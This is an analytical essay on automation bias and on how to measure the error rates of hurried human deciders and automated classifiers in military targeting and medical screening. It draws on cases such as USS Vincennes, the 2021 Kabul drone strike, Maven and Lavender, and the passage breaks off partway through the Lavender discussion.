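# Automation bias and the errors of hurried people and automated classifiers in repeated high-stakes decisions

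## The decision to be judged and the terms for its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Researchers studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s, and it has since become a concern in most fields where people get advice from software and mistakes do serious harm, including medicine, policing and war. It is part of the larger question of whether an army or a hospital should let a classifier assist, or even replace, people who must decide in a hurry. A classifier is a system that sorts cases into kinds (target or not a target, tumour or healthy tissue), usually by giving each case a score. Hurried people get many cases wrong, and a classifier may get fewer wrong. The answer depends on how often each of them errs and in which direction, how many cases each handles, and what people do once they have seen the classifier's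 output.

### A decision that somebody makes thousands of times

Someone sorts cases one after another on thin evidence, with little time for each and often no way to undo a mistake. A soldier at a checkpoint does this with approaching cars, an analyst with a list of suspected fighters, and a radiologist with mammograms. Repetition matters as much as speed. An inquiry can examine a single fateful choice, but after ten thousand small ones it makes more sense to ask how many were wrong, because even a very good decider will have got some of them wrong.

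Militaries increasingly give part of this sorting to decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American example, the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and twenty people to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders for decision in minutes, when this used to take hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. These figures measure speed and staffing, but not how often the choice of target was wrong,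 which is harder to find out.

A person can sort the cases alone, or a classifier can sort them alone, with its flags leading straight to action. In human review, the classifier flags cases and a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it. Although review may be the safe choice, even a diligent reviewer who sees only the flagged cases can dismiss false alarms but can't catch the real cases the classifier missed.

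### Four outcomes in ten thousand cases

Suppose a military unit has to sort 10,000 cases, each a person under observation. Of these people, 100 are real targets and 9,900 are civilians. The base rate is the share of real targets among all cases, here 1%. These round numbers are invented to show how the terms fit together.

Every decision has one of four outcomes. A flagged target is a true positive, and a flagged civilian is a false positive, or false alarm. An unflagged target is a false negative, or miss, and an unflagged civilian is a true negative. Suppose hurried people sort the 10,000 cases, and a classifier then sorts the same ones. The people catch 80 of the 100 targets and flag 10% of the civilians. The classifier catches 90 targets and flags 5% of the civilians.

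| | Hurried people | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (targets flagged) | 80 | 90 |
| False negatives (targets missed) | 20 | 10 |
| False positives (civilians flagged) | 990 | 495 |
| True negatives (civilians left alone) | 8,910 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | about 95% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 93% | about 85% |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) derives 22 measures from these four counts, so anyone selling a system has many to choose from. The one people quote most readily is probably accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. The classifier is more accurate than the people, since it makes 505 mistakes and they make 1,010. But a rule that never flags anybody would be more accurate than either, at 99%, even though it would miss every target.

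Baygin and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which a screening model catches 80 of the 100 real cases among 10,000 and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones. The model is 94.9% accurate, but it too is less accurate than the rule that flags nothing. When real cases are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how a decider handles the harmless ones.

The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the decider wrongly flags. The classifier's rate is 5%, but only about 15% of its flags are right, because civilians far outnumber targets. It flags 90% of 100 targets, which makes 90 flags, and 5% of 9,900 civilians, which makes 495, so 495 of its 585 flags are on civilians. A commander who hears the 5% figure could easily conclude that 95% of the flags are right.

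The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and s for the share of real cases that the decider catches. Then:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + sb]

With b = 0.01, f = 0.05 and s = 0.90 this comes to 0.0495 ÷ 0.0585, or 84.6%.

The result of that formula depends mostly on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues took a test with the same rates as the hurried people above (80% of real cases caught, 10% of harmless ones wrongly flagged) and varied only the base rate. The share of flags that were wrong rose from 11% when half of the cases were real to more than 99% when one case in a thousand was real.

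The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example, in which 10,000 employees of security agencies, ten of them spies, take a lie-detector test that is more accurate than polygraphs are in the field. Between 95% and 99.5% of those who fail would be innocent. If 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, took a test of the same quality, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. The council's panel concluded that the same holds for any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy. A classifier that did well against a column of military vehicles can therefore produce mostly wrong flags in a crowded town, where targets are rarer, even if its false positive rate stays the same.

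The National Research Council also points out that nobody ever knows the base rate in a screening programme, although rough bounds are possible. The base rate is unlikely to be easier to establish in war. So anyone who quotes the share of flags that were wrong in a live operation has either checked the flagged cases one by one or assumed how many real targets there were.

### Where to set the threshold

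When a classifier gives scores, somebody has to choose the threshold above which it flags a case. A lower threshold misses fewer real cases but wrongly flags more harmless ones. Baygin and colleagues show this with 2,000 test cases, a tenth of them real. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 82% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. At 0.28, it caught 95% and wrongly flagged about 19%. The lower threshold found 26 more real cases and added about 240 false alarms.

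A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of error. If accuracy stays the same, the National Research Council explains, moving the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other. The council's panel wanted agencies to make that tradeoff as a deliberate policy choice, which seems right, because the tradeoff happens whether or not anyone has thought about it.

Hurried people have thresholds too, though they seldom write them down. A frightened guard who treats every fast car as an attack is using a very low one. This complicates comparisons between people and machines. In the invented example, the comparison is easy because the classifier is better on both errors. A real classifier might catch more targets than people do but also flag more civilians. Part of that difference may come from the threshold someone chose rather than from how well the classifier tells targets from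 civilians.

### Leaning on the classifier too much or too little

So far the people and the classifier have worked separately. Seeing the classifier's flags changes people's judgment and can cause errors that neither set of error rates predicts.

The study of automation bias began in aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported that most pilots in a simulator followed an electronic checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, then studied the problem for years with the psychologist Linda Skitka. *Automation Bias*, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, still called it "a recently documented factor" and defined it by the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for and weighing information.

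*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the joint work, distinguishes two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong automated advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. In the invented example, a reviewer who approves a strike on one of the 495 flagged civilians despite contrary evidence on the screen commits an error of commission. A sentry who would normally have spotted one of the ten missed targets, but stopped looking because no alert came, commits an error of omission. An aid can improve overall performance and still cause both kinds of error, as it did in Skitka's experiments.

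The idea of automation bias came from aircraft cockpits, but it now applies more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in decisions that people make with the help of AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The causes of automation bias are less settled. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) groups the explanations into two kinds: people accept the machine's answer to save the effort of checking it, or they trust the machine too much. From these it distinguishes weak automation bias, where someone never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where someone looks at it and follows the machine anyway. The paper's military example seems to be of the strong kind. In Iraq in 2003, operators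 of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, although they had noticed that some of the displays were incorrect.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a wrong approval counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available and the person had a reasonable chance to use it. By this definition, errors that a reviewer makes because of an impossible workload are not automation bias.

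They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list suspected fighters. They cite evidence that analysts often approved its targets after only a few seconds, and conclude that the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, since the analysts had no time to check. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, that level of confidence should be examined, but if the early reports are right, the time that analysts had should be. Calling both problems "automation bias" would suggest retraining the analysts, which might fix neither.

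People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice although it is correct, or more reliable than their own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked participants to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and then to stake a bonus on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model forecast better in all five studies, but participants who had seen it make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Participants were also slower to forgive a model than a person for the same error.

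Aversion has also led to disaster in combat. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The paper attributes much of the contrast between AEGIS and Patriot to the two services, because the Army ran Patriot with a bias towards the system and the Navy ran AEGIS with a bias towards the human. A rule that people should trust the machine less would have helped in the Patriot incidents but done harm aboard the Vincennes.

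A reviewer needs to trust each flag according to how likely it is to be correct. In the invented example, a reviewer who approves all 585 flags treats them as certain, although about 85% are wrong. One who rejects them all harms no civilians but misses all 90 real targets. Knowing that the classifier is "95% accurate" would not prevent either mistake.

Anyone who approves such a system, or judges somebody else's approval of it, must therefore determine who errs less per decision, how many errors follow in total, and which errors matter more. In the example, the classifier makes half as many errors per decision as the people do. The total depends on the caseload, the number of cases examined in a given period, so a classifier that takes on twice the people's caseload flags as many civilians as they did. The counts don't show which errors matter more, since a false positive may be a family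 in a car and a miss may be the crew that fires a rocket the next morning.

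## Measuring how often hurried people are wrong

In the invented example, hurried people miss 20 of the 100 targets and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 civilians. A real unit would have to measure its own error rates. Testing trained people on a set of cases would probably give the wrong rates, because people at work have less time and are more tired than people taking a test. Real cases also come far less often, and someone has usually told the people judging them what to expect. These differences can change how often people err, though not always in the same direction.

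An error rate also depends on which cases are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that radiologists err on 33% of films that contain an abnormality, and on about 4% of films in ordinary practice, where normal and abnormal films are mixed. The 33% is roughly a miss rate. The 4% is all errors divided by all cases, most of them presumably healthy, so, like accuracy, it makes radiologists look better at finding abnormalities than they are. If a classifier's 10% miss rate were compared with that 4%, the classifier would seem worse, even though it may miss a much smaller share of abnormalities.

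Much of the evidence on human error comes from radiology, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up often shows whether a radiologist was right. Similar checks are seldom available for decisions made in war.

### Speed and fatigue

People who decide faster act on less evidence, so beyond some point they make more mistakes, a pattern called the speed-accuracy trade-off. In one pilot experiment, five radiologists at a teaching hospital each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and 12 others, of similar difficulty, at twice that pace. They made major misses in 6 of the 60 scans they read at normal pace (10%) and in 16 of the 60 they read fast (about 27%). Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

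Hurry may affect false positives and false negatives differently. In another experiment, fourteen radiologists reported on three batches of 30 images at different speeds, and their false positives fell under time pressure. Nearly all coped with half their usual time, but they said they couldn't have kept it up.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a contrary result. Researchers compared past reports with and without errors and found almost no difference in how long they had taken. CT reports with errors had taken 25.8 minutes, against 25.0 for those without. But radiologists who choose their own pace can slow down for hard scans, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when they have to hurry. It was also small, with 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays. The experiments on forced speed were small too. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make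 more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin object to drawing general conclusions from a few radiologists reading a few scans.

It seems safe to believe that hurry causes errors, but the size of the effect is much less certain. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of omissions by 25%, while in the five-radiologist experiment, doubling the speed multiplied major misses by 2.7.

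The evidence on fatigue is also mixed. Neuroradiologists made more errors on shifts with more scans to read, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, which covers 1,006 X-rays, found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. It would be unwise to assume either that night shifts are worse by a standard amount or that they are no worse.

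### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can take as long as they like. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured this in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a breast-screening service. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw were cancers. None of the 14 radiologists reported spotting a planted case. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

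The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half of the cases were cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session. Evans and colleagues accept that the two settings differed in more than the base rate, but point out that people should, if anything, have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

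The false positive rate, however, fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance. In 10,000 cases with 100 real ones, people would miss 12 and raise about 2,670 false alarms at the session's rates, and would miss 30 and raise 1,980 false alarms at the clinic's. So a test with a high share of real cases makes people look better at finding them than they are at work, and it may make them look worse at clearing harmless cases.

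People seem to miss rare targets more often because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this shift in threshold, but no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else. Professionals shifted their thresholds about as much as novices did. The average shift was large, but smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the published figure is somewhat too high.

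The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. Caruso and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people included more doubtful items in it. Tasks that involve searching for a hidden object haven't reliably produced this effect.

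An analyst looking for fighters may seldom learn whether a suspect was one. As fighters become scarce, the analyst could miss more of them, as the radiologists did with cancers, or could start to see fighters in people who would not have looked suspicious a month earlier. Finding out which happens would require a test in the analyst's own job.

Giving people more time or a second searcher doesn't reliably reduce misses of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce these misses, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, to the long stretches of rare ones, but it also raised false alarms. Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*,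 Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

### What disagreement reveals

All these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right answers. When nobody does, researchers can still give the same cases to two people separately and see how often they disagree. If the question is yes or no and they give different answers, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree.

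*Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* cites a study in which radiologists disagreed with each other more than 30% of the time and with their own earlier readings more than 25% of the time. If those were yes-or-no judgments, the radiologists' average error rate was at least 15%, whatever the correct answers were.

The method works well in the invented example if the two analysts err independently. At the hurried people's error rates, they would disagree about 1,782 civilians and 32 targets, or 18.1% of the 10,000 cases. Half of that is 9.1%, close to their true error rate of 10.1%. But agreement between analysts who share a briefing is weak evidence that they are right. If both had read the same misleading intelligence and made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the method would give a minimum error rate of zero.

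### Calculating an error rate with HEART

Industries such as nuclear power and rail often can't wait for enough accidents to measure an error rate, so they estimate one. The practice is called human reliability analysis. One common method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, which the engineer J. C. Williams proposed in 1985. An analyst picks the generic type of task that best fits the job, takes the basic error probability published for it, and multiplies this by a factor for each condition that makes errors likelier:

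error probability = basic probability × [(M − 1) × p + 1] × (the same term for each further condition)

M is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply errors, and p is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. For a severe shortage of time, M is 11.

The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011) works through an example in which a crane moves a container over a production area. The basic error probability is 0.003. The team judged that the crew would be short of time, though not extremely so, and chose a multiplier of 6, which the formula gives when p is 0.5. This raised the error probability to 0.003 × 6 = 0.018, or 18 errors in 1,000 lifts. The team decided this was too many for a load that could break pipes full of flammable gas, and recommended relieving the time pressure.

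Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They went through about 25,000 papers and other sources, but only 180 papers met their standard. They kept most of the original figures, revised six and added two new conditions.

| Condition | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 |
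| Shortage of time | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Time of day (about 3 a.m. against 4 p.m.) | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 2 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.2 |

If the crane crew did the same lift under high stress at three in the morning, the estimate would be 0.018 × 2 × 2.4, or about 86 errors in 1,000 lifts. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, which is doubtful because a shortage of time is stressful.

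A HEART figure for soldiers is not comparable with a measured error rate for a classifier. The Energy Institute gives a basic error probability of 0.16 for complex tasks requiring high comprehension and skill, which is probably the nearest fit to identifying a target. The crane crew's multiplier of 6 raises that to 0.96, which is implausible because a soldier choosing between "target" and "civilian" by coin toss would be wrong only half the time. HEART also gives a single probability of failure, without separating false positives from misses. It is more useful for ranking conditions by how much they increase error, and shortage of time ranks far above stress or lost sleep.

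### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. The crew were short of time, distracted and under stress. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes.

The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an assault over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the United States had also told its commanders in the Gulf that they didn't have to wait for an attacker to fire first. This policy lowered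 the threshold for shooting before the crew had seen Flight 655, an airliner that took off 27 minutes late.

The ship's radar picked up the plane at once, 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, an operator querying its transponder got a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought that the equipment might still have been pointing at the airfield and caught a signal from a military aircraft there. The code appeared only once. But the operator had announced an F-14, and only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The plane didn't answer repeated radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off.

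When the plane was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor relaying tactical information began to report that it was descending towards the ship, although the sailor's own console showed it climbing. Three others on watch agreed with the report, though perhaps not independently. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the reports on, and said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt them". The large screens that Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude as it changed. Rogers decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

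The tapes and the witnesses' memories differed so much that the chief investigator asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of a story reject information that doesn't fit it. This is a stronger form of the expectation that makes radiologists miss rare cancers, but here it pushed people towards a false positive.

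The official record doesn't quite support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the ship's AEGIS system had identified the plane as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that the sensor data were accurate, but that AEGIS was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which was still left to human judgment. The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a wrong classification from their machine, but the crew of the Vincennes had no such classification to accept or reject. Some of them misread the accurate data, and others never checked. The case is better evidence of how people err under pressure than of algorithm aversion.

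The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have changed the decision in the time available. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. They may be right, but Flight 655 still counts as a false positive, because an error rate includes reasonable mistakes.

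Without the tapes, investigators would have had little to check the crew's memories against. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said in his first public account that the plane was diving, was outside its normal air corridor and was flying at more than 500 miles an hour. All three statements were wrong. People's own reports can contain the same errors as their decisions, so measuring how often people err in combat requires recorded data.

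### The Kabul strike and the wider pattern

People can be hurried even when they have more than a few seconds to decide. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an innocent man, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were under 18, according to the ages given by CIVIC, an organisation concerned with civilians in conflict.

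American forces were guarding the airport and expected an attack. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the targeting process took about eight hours. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, had said the strike was not rushed, but Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, concluded that eight hours made it difficult to do the careful analysis that might have caught the mistake.

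Camera footage from that afternoon shows Ahmadi filling plastic containers with water at his office. He did this because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Common Dreams (2021). When he later pulled into the courtyard of his home, the drone operator made a quick scan, saw one adult man greeting him, and fired. The military's investigators noted that the surveillance feed had obscured the identity of civilians, according to Airwars, a group that studies civilian harm. Said found confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), communication breakdowns and mistakes in carrying out the strike, but no negligence, according to CIVIC's summary. Confirmation bias is a reason to doubt that more hours alone would have saved Ahmadi, because analysts who believe they are following an attacker can use the extra time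 to collect more signs that they are right.

Larry Lewis, a defence analyst who worked on the US military's study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told PBS that he had analysed thousands of strikes and had seen the same patterns as in the Kabul strike "over and over again". He disputed the generals' view that there was no systemic problem. A source quoted in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) called such incidents "almost always an intelligence assessment problem" and never a problem with the choice of weapon. An article in Small Wars Journal divides the causes of civilian deaths in air strikes into misidentification, failure to notice civilians near the target, and deaths that the attacker expected and accepted. It argues that rushing makes error more likely in all three.

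Lewis draws on far more cases than any single inquiry, and his findings are good evidence that misidentification recurs. But they don't give an error rate, because he starts from strikes, particularly those that harmed civilians, and works backwards to what went wrong. If half of all harmful strikes turned out to begin with a misidentification, we would know a good deal about where to look for improvements. We still wouldn't know whether the people who made those errors were competent or dangerous, because ten misidentifications could come from fifty decisions or from five thousand.

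### What military records leave out

Calculating a true error rate requires counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Armed forces have only partial records of their false positives. Their counts of true positives may therefore be too high, because a wrongful strike that nobody uncovers can remain recorded as a success.

American officials first said the Kabul strike had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. Time notes that the military typically doesn't release details of its investigations into civilian casualties, and that in this case newspapers contradicted its account within days. Few strikes get that kind of attention. The New York Times calls the Pentagon's regular summaries of casualty incidents "bare-bones" and has reported that the military hid a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians.

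Official counts can be too low even when officials conceal nothing. In a 2014 report for the Center for Naval Analyses, Lewis examined why official American figures for civilian casualties from drone strikes were well below those of non-governmental organisations. According to Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, he attributed the gap to institutional cultures and methods of estimation.

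Unconfirmed mistakes can make the recorded error rate much lower than the real one. Suppose the unit in the invented example acted on all 1,070 of the people's flags, 990 of them on civilians, and later inquiries confirmed one in ten of the wrongful actions. The recorded error rate would be 99 in 1,070, or about 9%, when the real rate was about 93%.

Misses are harder still to count. A fighter the unit let go may attack someone a week later, but tracing that attack back to one decision would take luck. Hardly anybody records the correct decisions not to strike. When a drone crew watches a man for ten minutes and decides that he is a farmer, usually nothing happens that anyone would investigate. The false positive rate is a share of all harmless people examined, so it can't be calculated without counting the 8,910 civilians the unit rightly left alone. Evans and colleagues could count their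 healthy patients because the women's mammograms had stayed clear for at least two years, but no army does similar follow-up on the people it decides not to attack.

The practical alternative is to plant cases with known answers in people's ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to check their own performance. An armed force could do it in exercises, provided that the exercises had targets as rare as in the field, the usual workload and hours, the same kind of intelligence briefings, and a deadline. Observers would have to log every decision, including decisions to leave someone alone, and keep the sensor data so that nobody had to rely on memory. A paper test like the target-identification task that Kahn and colleagues gave to West Point cadets is much easier to run, but it leaves out most of these conditions.

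Even a good exercise can't reproduce the fear of being killed, or of letting others be killed. The military could at least report misses and false positives separately, since fear may well reduce one and increase the other. A frightened crew that fires sooner will miss fewer attackers but shoot at more airliners.

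## Measuring how often the classifier is wrong where it will be used

A classifier is easier to test than a frightened crew. It can sort ten thousand recorded cases overnight, and software can log every decision, including decisions to leave someone alone. An army therefore has less excuse for not knowing its classifier's error rates than for not knowing its soldiers'. But the testers have to fix the threshold first, use cases from the place where the classifier will work, establish the truth about each case from an independent source, and state which group of cases each error rate is a percentage of. If they skip a step, even an accurate test result can be badly wrong as an estimate of errors in the field.

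### Fixing the threshold

An error rate belongs to a classifier at a particular threshold. In the invented example, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 targets and flags 5% of the 9,900 civilians. Suppose the same software would give these results at a higher and a lower threshold:

| Threshold | Targets caught | Targets missed | Civilians flagged | False positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
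|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 1% | about 59% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 5% | about 85% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 990 | 10% | about 91% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more targets and flags 396 more civilians, or about 20 civilians for each extra target. Lowering it from middle to low finds only five more targets and flags another 495 civilians, or 99 for each extra target. Of the 500 extra flags in this second step, 495 are wrong, but this is hard to see in the last column, where the share of wrong flags rises only from 85% to 91%.

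Most useful classifiers behave roughly like this, because they give the clearest cases the highest scores and more doubtful cases lower ones. Anyone who wants to lower a threshold to get more targets should ask for the error rate among the extra flags.

Testers also need to choose the threshold before they see the results. If they try twenty thresholds and report the best, part of its success will be luck with those cases. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rates on a fresh set. If somebody changes the threshold once the classifier is in use, the measured rates no longer apply.

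### Using cases from the place of use

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, is a well-known example of a classifier that did worse in conditions unlike those it was trained on. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and in bad conditions, such as snow, its accuracy fell below 30%.

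*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. A unit in the Philippines that relied on the Afghan test would have expected more than twice the success it got. The algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

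These figures are out of date because the software has changed a good deal since then, and the newer numbers mostly measure volume. GZERO Media (2026) reports, from an interview with Manson, that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The 60% figure is no longer a reliable measure of Maven's accuracy, but the higher volume doesn't show that its accuracy has improved. According to The Wire China, every US military command now uses Maven, so a single accuracy figure for all of them would be of little use.

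Even in 2024, "60% correct" was hard to interpret. It could be a catch rate, meaning that Maven found 60% of the objects in the pictures. A commander would then worry about launchers that Maven missed, and wouldn't know how often it raised false alarms. It could also mean that 60% of Maven's labels were right, in which case the worry would be farm trucks with the wrong label, and the figure would leave out any objects Maven never labelled.

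A test set from the place of use should contain a realistic variety of the cases the classifier will process there. In a town, these include ambulances, funerals, men carrying pipes, and people who share phones. Most cases will be harmless, so a test set full of tanks and empty road would leave out the people the classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the unit tests its classifier on 100 civilians from the town and it flags none of them. The false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

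If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would give them such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100 clean cases the upper limit is 3%, and a rate of 3% would mean almost 300 wrongly flagged civilians among the 9,900. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the unit would need about 3,000 civilians without a single false alarm.

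Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because targets are rare. If the testers pick 1,000 people at random from the town, about 990 will be civilians and ten will be targets. The classifier will wrongly flag about 50 of the civilians, so the testers can place its false positive rate between roughly 4% and 7%. But if it misses one of the ten targets, its true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

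The testers can solve this by adding more real targets. A test with 500 targets and 500 civilians would measure both rates reasonably well. At the middle threshold, the classifier would flag 450 of the targets and 25 of the civilians, so only about 5% of its flags would be wrong. In the town, 85% of its flags would be wrong at the same threshold. A salesman could therefore mislead buyers by quoting the 5%, even though it is accurate for the test. The miss rate and the false positive rate from such a test are usable, but the share of wrong flags has to be recalculated with the base rate of the place where the classifier will be used.

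All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight over one village don't count as 300 cases, since whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause one in the others.

### Establishing the truth

Somebody has to determine which test cases were really targets without relying on the classifier's own data. Suppose a fighter gives his phone to his son, and the classifier flags the son. A checker who looks up the same phone records will find the fighter's number and mark the flag as correct. If 20% of the flags are wrong and the checker notices only half the mistakes, the measured error rate will be 10%.

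Better evidence would come from something the classifier never used, such as captured membership lists or a witness who knows the person. Such evidence is often scarce in war, and it goes out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school in Minab, Iran, that a Tomahawk missile hit in 2026 had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. A case with no independent evidence should be labelled "unknown". Dropping the unknown cases will probably make the classifier look more accurate, because the people whose status is hardest to establish are likely to be the ones it gets wrong.

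The testers also have to define who counts as a target before they start. An armed group that governs a territory employs police officers and clerks as well as fighters. If the testers classify the police as fighters, every flagged police officer counts as a correct flag, and the error rate falls even though the classifier is flagging the same people.

### Lavender's reported 10%

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to list suspected fighters in Gaza. It is a rare case of a military classifier whose error rate has become public, though the army disputes most of the account. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. It analysed information on most of Gaza's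 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would not catch men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

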